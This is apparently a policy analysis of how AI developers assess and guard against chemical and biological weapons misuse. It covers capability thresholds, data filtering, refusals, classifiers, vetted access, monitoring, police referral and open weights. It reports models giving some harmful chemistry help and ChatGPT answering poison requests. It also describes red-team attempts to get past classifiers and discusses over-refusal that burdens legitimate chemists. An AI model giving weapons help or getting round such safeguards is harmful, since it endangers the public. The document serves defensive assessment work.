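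On the published evidence, Mythos 5.1 is probably below CB-2 for biological weapons, but whether it is below CB-2 for chemical weapons is unresolved. Anthropic states several limits of its evidence, in line with the STREAM reporting standard, but its single label of "CB-1 but not CB-2" doesn't reflect them. Anthropic could make this clearer by giving separate verdicts for biological and chemical weapons and allowing "unresolved" as a verdict.

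### What precaution costs

Precaution can make a model less useful to people with no harmful purpose. When Fable 5's filters detect a restricted topic in Anthropic's own apps, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user sees a notice. For outside developers who connect their software directly to the model, the filters block the request by default. Anthropic says it prioritized wide, robust coverage so it could release Fable 5 sooner, and planned to make the filters more precise later.

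The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, complains that a "sometimes comically" broad range of biology questions sends users to the older model. This is one user's impression rather than a measured error rate, but it is consistent with Anthropic's account. Vetted researchers can apply for fuller access, although applying takes time.

Chemists may be less affected. On Opus 5, Anthropic monitors for chemical risks but blocks only high-priority weapons content that has no ordinary scientific use. It is less clear how far the wider restrictions on Fable 5 affect chemistry. One passage in Anthropic's June card lists chemistry among the topics that trigger them, while another mentions only biology.

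Mythos 5, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 have these wider restrictions on biology research in their general-access versions, although none is officially CB-2. Opus 5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 have only the narrower filters. In practice, Anthropic has therefore created an intermediate level of protection, which is close to what gentic.news recommends. Anthropic justifies the extra restrictions by citing the stronger models' advanced abilities rather than a defined threshold. A published definition of the intermediate level would let outsiders check whether the company applies it consistently.

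A precautionary label also becomes less informative when it covers almost every model. Anthropic judged that Claude Sonnet 5 gave only limited help to attackers who could not otherwise develop such weapons, but was less certain about attackers with existing expertise. It gave Sonnet 5 the same chemical and biological protections as Opus 5. CB-1 now covers both small and large models, so readers cannot tell from the label which are more dangerous.

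Once protections are in place, Anthropic may put less effort into finding out whether a model has crossed a threshold. This saves time as long as the protections work. If they failed, the company would need to know what the unprotected model could do, and for chemical weapons it might have very little evidence.

### How company thresholds fit the law

Anthropic also uses CB-1 and CB-2 in its Frontier Compliance Framework, in which it explains how it meets its legal duties. Anthropic says the framework covers California's SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models.

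Anthropic's CB-1 and CB-2 thresholds describe what a model can help someone do and specify no number of casualties, while the laws in California, New York and Illinois share a threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries. An attack that seriously injured 60 people would exceed the legal threshold, but Anthropic might not consider the damage catastrophic. A model could therefore pose a risk that matters under state law without reaching CB-1.

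The chemistry experts' ratings of Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 do not by themselves establish the foreseeable and material risk that SB 53 requires, though they might seem to show the expert-level help that the statute mentions.

SB 53's exclusion for public information makes the comparison harder, because Anthropic found that both models mostly recombined and extended published knowledge. CB-1's definition has no such exclusion, so help that saved an attacker months of searching could count towards Anthropic's threshold but not California's.

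## Choosing safeguards and checking that they work

A developer that decides a model needs stronger protection can act before training, during training, during each conversation and when choosing customers. Every safeguard stops some attackers and hinders some legitimate users. The published evidence comes mostly from biology and cybersecurity, so an assessor of chemical risk will often have to ask developers for unpublished results.

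### Removing hazardous material from training data

Language models learn from collections of text, and a developer can remove documents on dangerous subjects before training. This mainly guards against misuse by non-experts, who rely on the model for knowledge. A trained team may already have that knowledge, and a government can train a model on its own data.

The best evidence comes from *Deep Ignorance* (2025), in which O'Brien and colleagues trained models on filtered data and tested them on biology questions that stood in for more dangerous ones. The models kept their general knowledge, but did no better than chance on the biology questions when they did not see a list of possible answers. Filtering also lowered their scores on multiple-choice questions, though less than a rival method that alters a model after its main training.

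Filtering has a clearer advantage when someone tries to retrain a model to restore the missing knowledge. According to *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), one filtered model resisted such retraining ten times better than models with the best safeguards added later. That model was small by current standards, with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned). A larger model might work out more of the missing material from what remains. Early language models sometimes picked up knowledge that did not seem to be in their training data.

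Neither result covers chemistry, where filtering may be harder. Facts about toxic chemicals appear in safety manuals, medical textbooks and pesticide research, so removing whole documents also removes useful material, including information a model needs to warn chemists about hazards. Filtering individual words and phrases instead could reduce this loss. Most leading developers already do some basic filtering, so an assessor should ask what they removed and how much worse the model became at ordinary toxicology.

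Filtering also affects only what a model has learned. An AI agent with a search engine can look up some of what it never learned, so filtering protects less against someone who uses one.

### Training models to refuse

Developers also train models to refuse dangerous requests, which is meant to guard against misuse by non-experts and by people who direct AI agents. NTI's *Risky Business* describes how OpenAI trained its ChatGPT agent to refuse such requests and to avoid giving step-by-step instructions for risky biological work.

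There is little published evidence on how reliably models refuse harmful chemistry requests. In cybersecurity, Anthropic reports that an outside partner sent Claude Fable 5 harmful requests and that the model complied with none. But each request was a single message, while real projects take long exchanges. The result also reflects all of the model's safeguards together, so it does not show how much refusal training contributed. Anthropic also found that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes gave small amounts of help with chemical weapons while operating a computer, which suggests that developers need to test refusals in agent tasks as well as in conversation.

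Refusals can leave legitimate users without an answer, which can matter a great deal to a doctor treating a poisoned patient. According to a Wall Street Journal investigation summarised in The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*, OpenAI executives told staff that models should not refuse too often, because they might block health researchers. The concern is legitimate, but it also suits a company that wants satisfied customers. An assessor therefore needs to know both the share of harmful requests that the model answers and the share of harmless ones that it refuses, because a model that refused everything would have a perfect score on the first measure.

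### Classifiers that screen conversations

A classifier is a separate AI system that reads a conversation and can stop the main model from answering. It works against beginners, experts and people who direct agents, as long as they use the developer's own service. The developer can improve the classifier without retraining the main model.

Anthropic paid outsiders to look for weaknesses in Fable 5's classifiers. In more than 1,000 hours, none found a general way past the safeguards, although the UK AI Security Institute made some progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic reports these results for cybersecurity and gives no equivalent for chemistry. The US Commerce Department temporarily restricted two Anthropic models until the company fixed weaknesses that let people get around their safeguards, according to Newsit's *Το ChatGPT μπορεί να δώσει οδηγίες για κατασκευή βιολογικών όπλων*,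 a Greek news report. Anthropic says it aims to make any remaining weakness so slow and costly to exploit that its staff can notice and respond before many people use it.

Fable 5's classifiers interrupt fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but Anthropic says they catch most requests about biology and chemistry, so the average understates how often they interrupt chemists. If 2% of all sessions concerned those subjects and the classifiers interrupted nine in ten of them, those interruptions would make up only 1.8% of all sessions, although nearly every chemist would be affected. Developers should publish the rate for chemists separately.

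### Why most alarms are false

Even a very accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms when harmful requests are rare. In an invented example, a service receives 100 million requests a day, and one in a million is harmful. The classifier detects 99% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 99 | 1 |
| Harmless requests | About 100,000 | About 99.9 million |

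There are about a thousand false alarms for each true one. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from one in a thousand to about one in a million. Raising the detection rate from 99% to 100% would find one more in every hundred harmful requests without reducing the number of false alarms.

If a person spent five minutes on each alarm, the service would need more than 1,000 full-time reviewers. Like the staff who check laboratory orders, they might stop looking carefully. A second, more thorough classifier can reduce the load. Suppose it checks only the flagged requests, keeps 95% of the real ones and dismisses 99% of the false alarms. The reviewers would then see about 94 real cases and 1,000 false ones, which a dozen people could handle, but the service would miss five more real cases a day. The reduction in false alarms depends on the two classifiers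 making different mistakes, and both may well wrongly flag the same toxicologist's question.

Automatic blocking makes more sense than it may seem from these figures, because a user affected by a false alarm loses only one answer, and this matters even less if another model answers instead. Blocking 100,000 harmless requests a day to stop 99 harmful ones could be worthwhile if the harmful ones were dangerous enough, but closing 100,000 accounts or sending 100,000 names to the police would not be. Developers can therefore let software block a single answer, but they should require a person's judgement and more evidence before closing an account, and still more evidence before reporting someone.

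### Vetted access for professionals

Vetted access lets approved users past broad filters, so the filters block less legitimate work. It mainly addresses the threat from a trained team, because a skilled group that cannot pass the checks is left with the restricted model. In June 2026 Anthropic announced a programme that would give a small number of researchers Fable 5 without its biology and chemistry safeguards but with its cybersecurity safeguards still in place.

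No developer appears to have published evidence that such checks keep out the people they should. Useful evidence would include how many applicants the company turned away and whether testers with false credentials got through. People with real credentials can also have bad intentions, and Aum Shinrikyo recruited trained scientists. Approved users therefore still need some monitoring, but a company can monitor a few thousand known researchers far more closely than millions of strangers, and staff can ask a researcher about an odd request.

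The burden falls on people who do not qualify for access or cannot wait for it. Anthropic's programme is for life science organisations, and the company announced no equivalent for chemists who work on, say, industrial solvents. Researchers in countries that the developer knows little about may also struggle to prove who they are.

### Account monitoring and reports to the authorities

Monitoring a user across many conversations can reveal a pattern that no single request would show. It can address all three kinds of misuse, and records of an AI agent's actions may also help investigators trace a misaligned system. Anthropic now keeps all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days, including that of business customers. The company logs each time an employee looks at the data and says it will delete nearly all the data afterwards. Companies with trade secrets may dislike this, but 30 days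 is short for an assessor because a weapons project could last for months or years, and records of its early signs may be deleted before later ones appear.

#### The Wall Street Journal's account

In July 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that, beginning in the summer of 2025, hundreds of users around the world had asked ChatGPT about making poisons and biological weapons. OpenAI told the newspaper that most of the requests concerned poisons (Pearl, 2026, *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons*). ChatGPT answered some of the requests, and specialists who later reviewed the exchanges judged some of the answers accurate. OpenAI banned the accounts but did not tell the police.

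OpenAI replied that it trains its models to refuse harmful requests and evaluates them before release. Herald Business reports that the company also said its safeguards had become "significantly stronger" and that it contacts the authorities when it finds a credible, real-world danger.

The account is good evidence that refusals failed and that people ask such questions, but much weaker evidence of how many of those people were dangerous. Some may have been curious or testing the system, and CybersecAsia's *Investigative report reveals upgraded AI chatbot provided biological weapons instructions* (2026) notes the same uncertainty about similar requests to other companies' chatbots. The account also does not measure uplift, because nobody compared the answers with what the users could have found elsewhere. Pearl thinks reliable books are probably still more dangerous than chatbots. ChatGPT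 has hundreds of millions of users, so a few hundred people are roughly one in a million, but that counts only those OpenAI noticed.

#### Deciding when to call the police

A shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026 shows how difficult the decision can be. In June 2025, OpenAI's software had flagged an account linked to the attacker, and staff had reviewed it. The company banned the account but decided that the evidence did not justify a police referral. *Who Will Make Online Safety More Than A Promise?* (Bruno, 2026) reports that the company later learned of a second account, which means the ban had not ended the person's use of the service.

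In a letter to the Canadian government, OpenAI said it had since made its criteria more flexible, because a user planning violence may never mention the target, means and timing. It would now refer the account it banned in 2025. British Columbia sued the company in September 2026, and no court has yet decided whether OpenAI was responsible. The case involved guns, but the same problem would arise with toxic chemicals. Deciding whether to refer a user is harder when they ask a series of worrying questions without revealing a complete plan, because they may be, for example, researching a novel.

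Bruno argues that a duty to report every disturbing conversation would threaten privacy and overwhelm the police. In the base-rate example, reporting every alarm would send the police about 100,000 harmless cases a day, which supports his argument. But he also objects to a company using a threshold that nobody outside it can examine. *Closing the Reporting Gap* (2026) proposes a compromise in which the law requires companies to report clear threats and an independent body of experts decides borderline cases. Companies would still need to keep the number of cases they send to the experts manageable.

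#### US reporting proposals

When the Journal published its investigation, no federal law required AI companies to report users who asked about weapons. A bill that appeared in the House of Representatives on 25 June 2026 would require developers to report their models' dangerous capabilities, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). This is apparently the AI Incident Reporting Act. According to CybersecAsia, that act would give developers seven days to report dangerous capabilities and safety incidents, including chemical threats, and the most serious cases would go to congressional leaders within 48 hours.

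The bill is mainly about what models can do. As described, it might have required OpenAI to report that its model was giving dangerous answers, but not to name the people who asked. Newsit mentions unnamed bipartisan proposals that would cover users who seek information about weapons of mass destruction. Gluck and Fryc explain that some US bills on chatbots would also require emergency reports to the police, though such provisions tend to focus on self-harm.

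In September, OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory national rules that include incident reporting (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*). In December, 21 US prosecutors wrote to OpenAI and other companies asking for human review of high-risk conversations about firearms and referral of serious threats. They complained that OpenAI still had no mandatory policy of alerting the police about users who plan to harm others (ABC News, 2026, *Prosecutors want safeguards to stop AI chatbots from encouraging gun violence*).

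### When several layers fail together

Developers often defend imperfect safeguards by pointing out that they use several. If three layers each stop 90% of harmful users and fail independently, only one in a thousand gets past all three.

Real failures are unlikely to be independent. Suppose that 5% of harmful users are skilled enough to beat any of the layers. Each layer could still stop about 90% of harmful users if it caught nearly 95% of the others. But the three layers together would let through just over 5%, or 50 times as many as the simple calculation predicts. Those who got through would also be the most capable, so they would account for a disproportionate share of the expected harm.

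An assessor should ask for a test of the whole system, because testing each safeguard separately cannot show whether the same requests get past all of them. Testers can send harmless stand-in requests through the ordinary product and record which safeguard stopped each one, how long staff took to respond and what happened to the account. Chemists should use the same system for their normal work during the test, so that it also measures false alarms.

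### Why released weights weaken the developer's controls

A model's weights are the numbers it has learned, and anyone who has them can run the model. Several companies publish theirs. Once a user runs a model on their own computer, the developer cannot see or screen the conversations, check who the user is, or close their account. If the developer later finds a dangerous weakness, it can publish a safer version, but it cannot recall the copies that people already have.

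Refusal training stays in the weights when a model is shared, but other people can alter it. Data filtering resists retraining better because the model never learned the dangerous knowledge in the first place. Even so, a determined team with its own data could teach a filtered model that knowledge.

Published weights therefore matter for every threat model. A state-backed team can adapt a model in private, and a non-expert can benefit if someone distributes an altered copy. The developer could not monitor a misaligned system running on a private computer.

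How long a closed model's safeguards remain useful depends partly on how soon an open model matches its abilities. Pearl, a journalist, guesses that attackers could obtain a version of the most worrying 2026 models without safeguards in perhaps two years. The gap for chemical weapons could differ from the gap on general tests. If it is two years, strong controls on a closed model give governments and hospitals about that long to prepare before the same ability is available without controls.

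Developers can also lose this lead without releasing anything, because competitors may train models on a closed model's answers. Anthropic has a classifier to detect large-scale attempts to do this, partly because the resulting models might lack safeguards.

Publishing a model's weights lets a hospital analyse confidential records on its own computers and a university study the model without asking the company's permission. Much of the research on data filtering also aims to make open models safer. An assessor can support open release in general and still ask the developer to test what a model could do with its refusals removed, because a release cannot be reversed.

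### Protections that do not depend on the model

Some protections work whether an attacker learned from a chatbot, a book or a colleague. Controls on chemical supply are the most direct. Governments can license purchases of certain chemicals, and suppliers can check their customers and report thefts or suspicious orders. If such controls halve an attacker's chance of obtaining materials, they halve the overall chance of success, no matter how much AI helps at the other stages. They would also hinder a misaligned system that tried to buy chemicals through people.

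Chemical orders are harder to screen than some biological ones. AI industry leaders have urged Congress to make suppliers of synthetic DNA and RNA check orders for dangerous sequences, CybersecAsia reports. A genetic sequence contains information about its function, but an order for a common industrial chemical may look the same whoever places it, so suppliers also have to judge the customer and the purpose. Stricter checks burden farms, small manufacturers and schools. With automated laboratories, the buyer of the chemicals also may not be the person who wants the result.

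The OPCW working group therefore recommends a list of indicators that would help national authorities recognise the misuse of AI. Its suggestions include:

- acquiring or making toxic chemicals without a legitimate reason
- unusual patterns of requests to software that plans chemical synthesis
- anonymous access to such software for sensitive work
- rapid development of new precursors

The group proposes workshops with national experts to develop the list and wants to keep revising it as the technology changes.

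All of these indicators have innocent explanations. Drug companies develop new compounds quickly and may hide their identity from a software provider to protect their plans. Any one indicator would produce many false alarms, for the same reason that classifiers do. A combination would be more informative, especially if it included physical evidence, such as an unexplained purchase. But the software company, the supplier and the police each hold part of the evidence, so the list of indicators will be of limited use unless the law lets them share what they have. The OPCW could test a draft of the list on past cases and on records of ordinary research to see how often it would flag each.

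If prevention fails, detection and emergency medicine can still reduce deaths. They also help after an industrial accident or a release caused by a misaligned system. Suppose AI help accounts for 10 of the 40 deaths expected over a decade in the earlier example. Perfect safeguards on every model would prevent those 10 deaths. Better emergency care that saved a quarter of all victims would also prevent 10, even if AI turned out to add nothing to the risk.

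The OPCW group thinks AI could help by improving detectors and simulating chemical incidents for training. Simulations let staff practise situations too dangerous to stage, but a good result in one does not show that a hospital has enough staff or medicine. Unannounced exercises are a better check. They can show how long responders take to recognise a chemical release, warn nearby hospitals and begin treatment, and whether they protect themselves while doing so. Exercises take staff away from patients, and medical supplies expire, so preparedness requires steady funding even in decades with no attack.
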